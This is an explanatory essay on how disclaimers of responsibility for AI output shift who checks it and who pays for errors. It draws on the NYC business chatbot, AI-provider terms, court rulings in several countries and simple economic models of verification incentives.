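# How accountability disclaimers change incentives to verify AI output

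## What is a disclaimer of responsibility for AI output, and who could check the output?

A responsibility disclaimer is a statement or contract term in which a person or organisation denies responsibility for errors in something it supplies. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions or write text often attach one to what they pass on, and ask the reader to check the output. This practice involves two separate questions: who looks for errors before anyone acts on the output, and who pays when an error gets through. The legal duty to pay for harm is called liability.

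New York City's chatbot for business owners is a simple example. The city launched it in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop," according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Reporters from the news sites The Markup and THE CITY tested it the following spring and received answers that would have led owners to break the law. In two of these answers, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers (a federal rent subsidy) and told employers they could take a cut of their staff's tips.

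The chatbot's page already had a note that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the story broke, the city put up a more prominent note, according to THE CITY (2024). The new note described the bot as a beta product and told visitors to "always double-check its information" and not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the bot online. Later the city made visitors accept the bot's limitations before using it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A new administration took the bot down in February 2026.

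### Who can check what

A case like this involves four parties. The developer builds the AI system and supplies it to others. Here that was Microsoft, whose Azure AI service powered the chatbot. The deployer, here the city, uses the system and passes its output on. The recipient was a shopkeeper who typed in a question. The tenant whom a landlord turned away on the bot's advice would be a third party, someone harmed by an AI error who never dealt with the developer or the deployer about the error. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer, as with OpenAI, which builds ChatGPT and offers it to the public.

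Each of them could put in a different amount of verification effort, which is the time and money spent looking for errors in an output before anyone uses it. A shopkeeper who thinks an output may be wrong but uses it without checking has put in no verification effort.

Microsoft can test its system on thousands of questions before selling access, and a single fix reaches every customer. But it doesn't know how each customer will use the system. TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law* reports that Reuters found the bot saying New York shops no longer had to accept cash, although they must. A software engineer across the country has little reason to know that rule or to expect shopkeepers to ask about it.

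The city was much better placed to check the bot's answers. It employs people who know the rules, and it could find out what owners usually ask. Reporters found the errors by testing the bot without any inside access. Before launch, officials could have asked the bot the 100 most common questions and had the relevant departments check its answers. At an hour per answer and a generous $100 per hour, this would have cost $10,000. Building the bot's foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

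Testing of this kind would not catch every error, because rewording a question can change the chatbot's answer. Officials also can't read every live reply before it is sent unless they staff the chatbot like a help desk. Checking is easier for a deployer that uses AI to draft a report or a news article, since somebody can read the whole text before publication.

The shopkeeper sees one answer, to a question she asked because she did not know the rule. To check it, she can follow the links, call the city or pay a lawyer. Andrew Rigie, who directs the NYC Hospitality Alliance, a business group, told reporters that having to check an answer with his lawyers "defeats the purpose". If a thousand owners ask about cash and each spends half an hour checking, they spend 500 hours on something an official could have settled in one. The deployer's advantage shrinks when every recipient asks something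 different. The recipient also knows which answers she means to act on, so she can check only those.

The tenant cannot check the answer because she never sees it, and she doesn't see the notice on the chatbot's page either. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes two Munich publishers in the same position. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked them to scams and subscription traps. A diligent reader could have opened the cited sources and found that they made no such claim, but the publishers had to hope that readers would do so.

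### Three notices that look alike

People use the term "AI disclaimer" for at least three kinds of notice, each of which can appear without the others.

A disclaimer of responsibility concerns who pays for losses caused by AI output. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the preceding twelve months. The cap does not depend on how often ChatGPT makes mistakes.

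An error warning is a notice that the output may be wrong. New York's original note was one. It didn't specify who would bear the loss if visitors acted on a bad answer, and posting such a note doesn't necessarily change a city's liability. The later instruction not to use the responses as legal advice goes further, because it gives the city something to cite if an owner complains.

An AI label is a notice that AI generated or altered the content. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make clear when a person is dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic output (Vonk, 2026, *When your agent promises something that is not true*). Accurate and inaccurate output can carry the same mark, so readers still have to find out whether the content is correct and who takes responsibility for it.

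In practice, companies combine the three. In its terms for Copilot, its consumer chatbot, Microsoft (2025) put "It can make mistakes" and "Use Copilot at your own risk" in the same short paragraph. The first is an error warning, which does not by itself change anyone's legal position, while the second is an attempt to shift losses to the user. The paragraph also said Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only". Microsoft has since agreed to update that wording, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

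A responsibility disclaimer changes its issuer's incentives by altering what the issuer stands to lose from an error. An error warning can only work by influencing the reader, if it works at all.

### It matters who disclaims

A developer and a deployer can disclaim responsibility in nearly the same words and leave very different people to do the checking.

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models to firms that build products on them. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and does not warrant that they are accurate. Customers are responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit the intended use, "including where human review is appropriate", before using or sharing them. With some exceptions, the terms cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that spends $500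 a month could recover at most $6,000 for a bad output, and nothing for lost profits. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement likewise made business customers "solely responsible" for their use of outputs and for evaluating their accuracy.

This pushes responsibility towards the deployer, who can often check the output. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* goes beyond a disclaimer and requires business customers to build technical and operational safeguards into the applications they make with Microsoft's AI services. A small deployer may still struggle to check the output. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on American liability law, asks whether users should bear all these risks when some are small businesses with little or no technical expertise. Such customers have little or no power to negotiate the terms.

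Anthropic's contract also requires the customer to notify its own users that factual assertions in the output "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". A warning on a company's chatbot that answers could be wrong may therefore be there because the AI developer required it, so it is weak evidence that the company has skipped its own checks. Posting the warning also does not release the company from its duty to evaluate outputs, which Anthropic imposes in the same clause.

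Developers also accept some responsibility for output. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that Claude's output violates someone's intellectual property, unless the customer should have known that its use infringed. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a comparable promise to customers who build on its models. A deployer cannot search a model's training data for copied passages, but it can look up whether shops must take cash. This division of responsibility roughly matches who can check the output, though pressure from large customers would explain it about as well.

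When individuals use these products directly, there is no deployer between them and the developer, and similar terms apply to the recipient. OpenAI says individual users "must evaluate Output for accuracy", with human review as appropriate, before they use or share it. Microsoft asks Copilot users to check information before they "make decisions or act". In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs without "independently confirming their accuracy". A user who forwards the output to a client becomes a deployer.

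These three companies are typical of the market. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat) that applied to EU customers in November 2025. Two annotators coded each set of terms against 59 questions. None of the six providers gave any assurance of accuracy. All six made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs complied with the provider's rules, and liable for the outputs, particularly when a third party complained. None gave users guidance on how to meet that responsibility.

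Pandit and colleagues conclude that consumers carry duties they cannot fulfil, because they neither see nor control how the model works. This is convincing for duties like respecting copyright, since a user cannot tell whether a paragraph reproduces a protected text. It is less convincing for checking plain facts, since a user with time and some idea of where to look can find a city ordinance without access to the model.

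A deployer's disclaimer shifts responsibility to recipients, who are often the people least able to check the output. New York, for example, asked shopkeepers to double-check statements about its own rules. However, a translation agency that sends a machine draft to a chemist may be right to leave the technical terms to her, since she will spot a wrong compound faster than anyone at the agency. Organisations mostly provide chatbots to people who know less than they do, though, because those people are the ones who have questions.

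Courts enforce only some of this wording, and the companies limit their disclaimers to what the law permits. The tenant and the Munich publishers never agreed to anyone's terms, so a contract between a developer and a deployer doesn't settle who compensates outsiders like them.

### The incentive problem

The worry about deployers is moral hazard, economists' term for taking less care when someone else bears the loss. A driver with full insurance may park on a street he would otherwise avoid. If a disclaimer moves the loss from a wrong answer onto the reader, the deployer has less reason to pay for checks that would catch the error before the reader does.

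Recipients are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anthropic warns in its consumer terms that outputs can look accurate because they are detailed and specific. Experiments can show how far a warning counteracts this bias. If it does not, a deployer may check less because it expects recipients to check, while recipients assume that an organisation would not publish answers it had not checked.

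New York's experience is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. The city strengthened its notice after the errors became public, but according to The Markup it also improved some of the answers and appeared to limit which questions the bot would take. Bad publicity could explain both the stronger notice and the changes to the bot. One case isn't enough to tell whether the city used the notice instead of checking or alongside it.

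It is unclear whether organisations that disclaim responsibility for AI output check it less carefully than they otherwise would, and whether anyone who later receives it makes up the difference. Some legislators have tried a different approach, the review exemption, which lets a publisher leave off the AI label if a person has reviewed the text and, under some laws, only if someone also holds responsibility for it. It is equally unclear whether this exemption leads to more checking. Both approaches rely on there being a text to check, but Anthropic and Microsoft already make users responsible for actions that their systems take on a user's behalf, such as operating software, and an action may be complete before anyone can check it.

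## When does a disclaimer shift legal responsibility?

A disclaimer changes what its issuer stands to lose only if courts enforce it or potential plaintiffs believe courts would. Enforcement depends largely on who is suing. Courts usually hold a business to the terms it accepted, but they protect consumers from some terms. The terms do not bind third parties, because they never accepted them.

### What a contract can exclude

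Courts usually enforce a contract clause that divides losses between two companies, because either company could have negotiated the clause or bought insurance. A firm that spends $500 a month on Claude should expect a court to apply the liability cap in Anthropic's terms, which would be $6,000 (a year of fees), even if a wrong answer cost the firm far more.

The law limits what a disclaimer can excuse. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that excuse people from their own fraud or wilful injury to others. New York courts won't apply a liability cap to gross negligence, roughly a reckless indifference to other people's rights. English and German judges can strike out unreasonable standard terms between two companies. These exceptions preserve some incentive to act on known problems. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault and kept selling could lose its cap, while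 one that merely tested too little would probably keep it.

Consumers get more protection, especially in Europe. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the contract to their detriment. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops traders from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and lets courts reject other unfair terms and notices. American law varies by state and is generally more favorable to companies, so a user who clicks "accept" on a $100 liability cap may well be bound by it.

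A contract binds only the parties who made it, so the terms between Microsoft and New York City cannot remove any claim a tenant has. The developer and the deployer can still agree on an indemnity, a promise by one to reimburse the other. The tenant then sues whichever of them the law makes liable, and the indemnity determines who finally pays.

### Careless statements

Most chatbot errors are wrong statements, and the person who relies on one often has no contract with the deployer that covers its accuracy. In two English cases, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set out when a disclaimer protects someone who makes a careless statement.

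In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, which replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Heller gave the reference free of charge and "without responsibility". Easipower collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000.

The judges accepted that a person who gives careless information can owe damages for purely financial loss, even without a contract. The duty arises when someone with special knowledge takes responsibility for an answer and should know that the other person will rely on it. Heller had refused that responsibility in the letter that gave the reference, so it owed no duty. The trial judge had found the bank careless, but the disclaimer protected it from liability, so it had no legal reason to check the reference more carefully.

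Parliament then passed the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which allows a business to exclude liability for negligence only where that is reasonable, and never for death or injury. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the judges applied this test to a house survey. Mrs Smith was buying a modest house and paid her mortgage lender about £37 for a valuation. The surveyor reported that the house needed no essential repairs. He had missed that the chimney lacked proper support because the chimney breasts below it had been removed. About 18 months after she moved in, bricks from the chimney crashed through the roof space into a bedroom.

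Mrs Smith won even though the paperwork disclaimed responsibility and told her to get independent advice, much as AI companies now tell users to check the output. Lord Griffiths, one of the judges, asked whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether she could practicably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could better bear the loss or insure against it. The judges also knew that around 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation and did not commission their own survey, so the surveyor had little reason to expect Mrs Smith to do otherwise.

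Lord Griffiths's questions fit New York's chatbot well, though English law doesn't govern it. The city could check the answers far more easily than a shopkeeper could, so a disclaimer looks about as weak there as the surveyor's. The judges in *Smith* left open whether the result would differ for commercial property or very expensive houses, where buyers can be expected to pay for their own survey. A property company that asks a chatbot to value a factory is closer to the advertising agency.

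### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's own chatbot is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot after his grandmother died. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot replied that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not give that discount retroactively and refused his claim.

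The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, the kind of claim that *Hedley Byrne* made possible. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The words "a separate legal entity" are his summary of the airline's argument, and its representative may have put it differently.

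Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot's answer linked to. Rivers replied that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. This reasoning directly counters the argument that recipients should check for themselves, at least where the deployer is the natural source of the information.

The case provides much less evidence about disclaimers. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal did not rule on a notice like New York's, placed beside the chat window, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

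The award was also small, at about US$600. Checking New York's 100 most common questions might have cost $10,000, as much as about 17 such awards. Air Canada was probably more worried about bad publicity than about the award.

In *AI and Liability*, security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) draws a broader lesson from the case. If companies could blame a faulty AI system for mistakes, he argues, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI just to escape liability, even if the AI made more mistakes than the people it replaced.

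### Warnings and libel

Libel is a false written statement that damages someone's reputation. The victim is usually a third party, so a disclaimer cannot waive her rights. It might still help the company if it stops readers from taking the output as a statement of fact.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, rejected that defence in *Large Libel Models*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy before any of the rulings below. A newspaper that accuses a man of child abuse cannot escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. American law also holds people liable for repeating a rumour, even if they call it a rumour and say they don't believe it. Volokh argues that if open disbelief does not protect the speaker, a note that the output may contain errors can't either.

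He makes an exception for text that its publisher presents as fiction or parody, because such text contains no factual claims. AI companies could label their chatbots that way, and Microsoft came fairly close when it described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only." But few people would pay for a research assistant whose output was labeled as fiction.

By contrast, in the first major American ruling, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued the company over a false summary that ChatGPT gave Frederick Riehl, a journalist. Riehl had asked it to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Walters had embezzled money (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

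The judge ruled for OpenAI for three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length.

OpenAI's warnings counted towards the first two. Riehl had seen them repeatedly, knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses", and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. To prove fault, Walters, a public figure, had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The judge found that OpenAI had done neither, citing its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings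 to users. An expert for OpenAI called those efforts "industry-leading", and Walters offered no evidence against this.

Volokh's argument and the ruling are compatible if the ruling is about Riehl alone. Riehl already doubted the output, so it misled nobody, and the warnings added little to what he knew. But the judge's reasoning can support a broader rule, under which any user who has seen the notices should know not to believe an answer without checking it. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes the brief in which Walters argued against such a rule. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying she doesn't know if the story is true, and objected to a defence that rests on "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers". Goldman, also a law professor, thought the suit was terrible, but noted that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat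 defamation claims, there is little point in bringing more.

The narrow reading is better because the broad rule assumes that warned readers check the output. If most of them don't, the victim is harmed and the company still wins the case.

A commentary from the think tank AEI (2025) welcomed the decision because it encourages companies both to warn users and to work harder on reducing errors. The incentive to reduce errors comes only from the part of the ruling about fault. If a warning alone can show that the output was not a statement of fact, the company wins before the court considers how hard it tried to prevent errors. Even on fault, the incentive may be weak for the largest developers because, as Eric Goldman's blog points out, OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts would judge it by.

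In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to extend *Walters* to a case at an earlier stage, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued Google over 22 AI outputs that, among other things, falsely accused him of sexual assault and of taking part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it warns users about accuracy. She declined. She could not tell how prominent the warning was, what it said, or whether people who looked up Starbuck had seen it. The court will consider the warnings once both sides have produced evidence.

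Two other differences from *Walters* could matter more than the warnings. Under Delaware law, Starbuck does not have to show that readers believed the statements. He also says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 outputs appeared, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes does little to excuse repeating an error that someone has already reported.

Warnings can also help the person suing. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect lawyers to use AI companies' public statements about danger as evidence that harm was foreseeable. They also expect company lawyers to respond by pressing for less candour. Statements about specific dangers are riskier for the company than a disclaimer under a chat box. The judge in *Walters* held that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes.

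### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A Munich court has given the most detailed answer so far to the argument that users can check AI output themselves. News outlets reported the ruling on 12 June 2026, including Deutsche Welle in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), but the judgment is dated 28 May.

In January, a search for one of the two publishers with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes" and described the publisher's supposed tricks. The first source cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. The publishers complained on 2 February by letter, by email and through Google's online form. A search eight days later returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google replied asking for more information.

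Google argued that it was only showing other people's content, as a search engine does. German courts require search engines to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) held that the AI overviews were Google's own statements because they answered the question in new words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

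Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The judges accepted that both points might be true, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it with further research. German press law already applies this rule to people who read only the front page, so a publisher cannot rely on a correction inside if the headline makes sense on its own. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them.

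The judges noted that the overview had no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. A prominent notice might therefore help Google in a future case, but probably not much, because the rule about further research applies whether or not the reader was warned.

The judges were also unusually clear that Google could have checked an overview against the pages it drew on, if necessary by automated means, without contacting the people who wrote them. Google had not done so even after the publishers complained. The checking would have to be automated. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. His estimate is too high, because it assumes that every search produces an overview, but human reviewers could not keep up with even a hundredth of that number.

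The judges said it might be arguable that Google has to check a statement only after a complaint, but they did not decide this because the publishers had complained. If a complaint is necessary, Google has a reason to handle complaints well, but otherwise it has a reason to check overviews before anyone sees them. The publishers also sought an order to stop the statements, not damages. German law grants such orders without proof of fault, whereas a claim for damages would be harder.

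The Munich ruling is not final, and Google was set to appeal in June (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the same answer. A Hamburg court held a company responsible for its chatbot's fabrication in September 2025, and a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law in May 2026. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle part of the question. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because the overview in that case was not false.

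That convergence is less complete than Vetrugno suggests. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trade mark claim over AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its scents. In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges found that the search operator did not steer the content of the summaries and only created the technical conditions for showing what others had written. The trade mark claim, unlike a libel claim, depended on whether the operator had used the brand in its own commercial communication. Still, the Munich judges had held Google responsible because it alone controlled the algorithms, and it's hard to see how both descriptions of the same kind of product can be right.

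### Two statutes

Article 15 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) forbids manufacturers to limit or exclude by contract their liability to people harmed by defective products. Manufacturers are liable even if they were not careless. The 1985 directive had the same ban, but the new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

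A warning does not get around the ban. According to the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes at its start), warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, so Moffatt could not have used it to recover his fare, and the Munich publishers could not have used it either. Under the recitals, information is not a product, so lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's wrong advice on a medicine dose is defective software or just bad information. The directive mainly applies to developers. A clinic that only uses an AI system is not its manufacturer, although a company that sells the system under its own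 name can be.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, also applies to deployers. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. This rules out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada, and it will matter more for AI agents that act without someone approving each step.

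AB 316 stops a company from defending itself by blaming the AI, but it does not ban disclaimers or create any new liability. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. A deployer could argue, for example, that a user was partly to blame for ignoring a clear instruction to check the output.

### Where a disclaimer holds

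| Who is claiming | Disclaimer of responsibility | Warning that output may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Usually holds. Main exceptions are fraud and, in many places, gross negligence. English and German courts can also reject unreasonable standard terms. | Supports an argument that the customer should have checked, especially if it had the expertise. |
| Consumer | Often holds in the US. Fails in the EU and UK if unfair. Cannot exclude a claim under the Product Liability Directive. | Weak where the company knows that people rarely check, as in *Smith v Eric S Bush*. |
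| Third party | Does not bind her, whatever the developer, deployer and user agreed. | Disputed in libel. It helped OpenAI in *Walters*, the Delaware court has yet to decide, and in Munich the readers' ability to check was no defence. |

A disclaimer that would fail in court can still save its issuer money. In experiments by Meirav Furth-Matzkin (2019), tenants who read an unenforceable lease clause were much more likely to accept costs that the law placed on the landlord. Moffatt took Air Canada to a tribunal to claim a C$880 fare difference, but many customers would have given up when the airline first refused. Customers who have just read that they use a chatbot at their own risk are probably even less likely to pursue a claim. If the terms apply only as far as the law permits, customers also have to find out which parts are valid, and a lawyer's advice could easily cost more than the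 claim is worth.

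## Why would a disclaimer reduce checking, and when would it not?

A deployer deciding whether to check an answer compares the cost of checking with what it would lose from a mistake. A disclaimer reduces that loss, either because courts enforce it or because it discourages injured customers from pursuing claims. The deployer may still have enough reason to check, and a simple model can help show when.

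### What a check is worth to the deployer

Suppose a firm uses AI to answer a customer's question. Checking the answer costs k. The answer is wrong with probability e, and a check finds a share d of errors. An error that gets through does harm H, of which the deployer ends up paying a share s. The deployer also loses R in reputation, for instance because customers leave. Leaving aside how it divides the loss with the developer, it gains from checking when

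d × e × (s × H + R) > k

Suppose a check costs $20, 2% of answers are wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, each uncaught error does $5,000 of harm, and the deployer's reputation doesn't suffer (R = 0). On average, a check prevents 80% × 2% × $5,000 = $80 of harm, so it is well worth $20. A deployer that pays for all the harm will check. One that pays for a tenth of the harm saves only $8 by checking, so it won't. Checking saves the deployer money only if it pays for more than 25% of the harm.

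The deployer's incentive to check depends on s, the share of the loss it actually pays. If one injured customer in ten claims and recovers in full, s is 10% even if the disclaimer is void. A $100 liability cap, like the one OpenAI sets for many individual users, would bring s down to 2%.

Sometimes the disclaimer makes no difference. If a check cost $100, the deployer would skip it with or without a disclaimer, and should. If R is above $1,250, the deployer checks even when it pays for none of the harm, because 80% × 2% × $1,250 is $20, the cost of the check. If software could find as many errors for $1, a deployer that pays for only 2% of the harm would still run it, because each check would avoid $1.60 in expected losses.

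Reputational loss (R) is an unreliable incentive to check, because someone has to notice the error, trace it to the deployer and take their business elsewhere. New York's shopkeepers could not switch to another city government, so the city's reputation depended mostly on reporters. A disclaimer may also reduce R if customers who ignored the warning blame themselves.

A disclaimer is more likely to stop the checking of chatbot answers than of a widely read report, because one check of the report benefits every reader. If a thousand people rely on the same published answer, a single $20 check prevents $80,000 of harm, and the threshold share falls to 0.025%. Even a deployer with a $100 cap would save $1,600 by checking. If the thousand people each ask a chatbot something different, the deployer needs a thousand checks, and each has to justify its own $20 cost.

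In the model, a deployer either checks the output or doesn't. Real deployers can also choose between a glance and a full review, so those who bear a smaller share of the harm will often check less thoroughly rather than stop checking.

### When checking falls to the recipient

Victims can often prevent accidents too. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge drifted off in New York Harbor after the defendants adjusted its mooring lines badly. It hit a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. This is nearly the deployer's test above, with s at 100% and no reputation to lose. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (Feldman and Frost, 1998) points out that Hand applied his test to the victim, the barge's owner, which was suing for damages but should have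 kept an attendant on board.

Feldman and Frost credit Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) with the first formal economic model of accident law. Economists have since used such models to study which legal rules lead injurers and victims to take the right precautions when each side knows the rule and anticipates what the other will do.

Suppose the recipient's check costs $60 because she knows the subject less well than the deployer. Sarel notes in *Restraining ChatGPT* that even checking whether a cited source exists takes effort and possibly some expertise. If the disclaimer is complete, she bears the whole $5,000 loss. If she also knows the true error rate, she expects checking to save her $80, so she checks. She catches the same errors the deployer would have caught, but at three times the cost.

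A recipient who believes that only 0.5% of answers are wrong expects to save $20 and doesn't check, and nobody else checks either. She would check only if she thought the error rate was above 1.5%.

| Who checks | Cost of checking | Expected harm left | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Recipient | $60 | $20 | $80 |
| Both | $80 | $4 | $84 |
| Nobody | $0 | $100 | $100 |

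The figures for two checks assume that each finds 80% of the remaining errors. The second check prevents only $16 of harm, which is less than either party's check costs, so someone who thinks the other party has already checked is right not to check. A recipient who assumes that the deployer has checked would put the error rate at 0.4%, close to the mistaken belief in the example. She can therefore know exactly how often AI is wrong and still skip the check, because she wrongly believes that the deployer did one.

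If a thousand people read one published answer and each checked it, together they would spend $60,000 on a check the deployer could have done for $20. Some would probably leave the checking to others.

Feldman and Frost simplify further by assuming that any precaution works perfectly. They find that a rule of no liability fails in two cases. When both parties could prevent the harm at a reasonable cost but the injurer could do it more cheaply, the victim does it. When only the injurer could prevent it at a reasonable cost, nobody does. The rule works well in their other cases, including those where the victim could prevent the harm more cheaply. They assume that both parties know the costs and the risk. A recipient who underestimates the error rate creates a third failure, in which nobody checks the output even though she could have done so at a reasonable cost.

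Third parties, who can't check at all, are worse off still. Suppose the $5,000 loss falls on a tenant whom a landlord turns away because of a chatbot's answer. If she never sues, neither the deployer nor the landlord saves anything by checking the answer, even if both know that 2% of answers are wrong. If half the loss fell on the landlord, checking would save him $40 and cost him $60, so he still wouldn't do it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) models accidents in which a seller harms strangers who can't protect themselves. Of the three rules it compares, the worst is no liability and the best is strict liability, under which the seller pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. A disclaimer doesn't take away the tenant's claim, so the deployer's incentive to check depends on whether she finds out what happened and sues.

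### Prices can replace liability if customers can see the checking

Economists who defend disclaimers argue that customers will pay less for an answer if they bear the risk of errors, so a deployer can lose money by not checking even if it never owes damages.

In the example, a customer who knows that nobody has checked subtracts $80 from what she would pay for a perfect answer: $60 for her own check and $20 for the errors it would miss. If she can see that the deployer has checked, she subtracts only $20. Checking costs the deployer $20 and lets it charge up to $60 more, so it checks despite the disclaimer.

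Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, survey the models behind this argument. In an idealised market where customers see how careful each seller is, no liability is the best rule, because sellers take the right amount of care anyway and nobody spends money on lawsuits. The conclusion reverses when customers can't see the care, because a seller then gets the same price whether it is careful or not, so it takes minimal care.

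Shavell illustrates the difference with food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants keep their kitchens clean even without the threat of lawsuits. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more, because diners can't tell it from the others and its effect on the average is negligible. All the restaurants stay dirty, even though diners are right about the average risk. Shavell concludes that courts should not let a seller in this situation argue that its customers accepted the risk.

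A notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives readers, at best, a sense of the average risk. It doesn't help them distinguish a firm that reviews every answer from one that reviews none, since both may post it. This is a serious problem for the defence of AI disclaimers. A law firm choosing a research tool can test it on 200 questions with known answers, and can threaten to leave. The price argument is fairly strong for customers like that. It hardly applies to New York's chatbot, which was free and had no direct competitor.

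Sellers can also influence what customers believe. Michael Spence showed in 1977 that markets generally fail when customers misjudge how reliable a product is. Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, extended his model to let sellers change those beliefs. They found that misleading advertising could be profitable even under competition, but advertising that corrected customers' mistakes never was. In the example, a customer who believes in an error rate of 0.5% subtracts only $25 from the price, so telling her the truth would cost the deployer $55. Their result leaves out reputation and the laws against false advertising, which make lying less attractive but give a firm little reason to volunteer its error rate.

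### Accepting liability as a sign of quality

A deployer that checks its answers could try to prove it by promising to pay for errors. It would expect to pay $20 per answer in claims, compared with $100 for a deployer that doesn't check. A competitor that doesn't check could match the offer only by losing money, raising its price or starting to check.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes Spence's 1977 model, in which firms with better products offer larger warranties and customers come to treat a large warranty as a sign of quality. This requires many competing sellers, and customers who know how warranties and quality are related.

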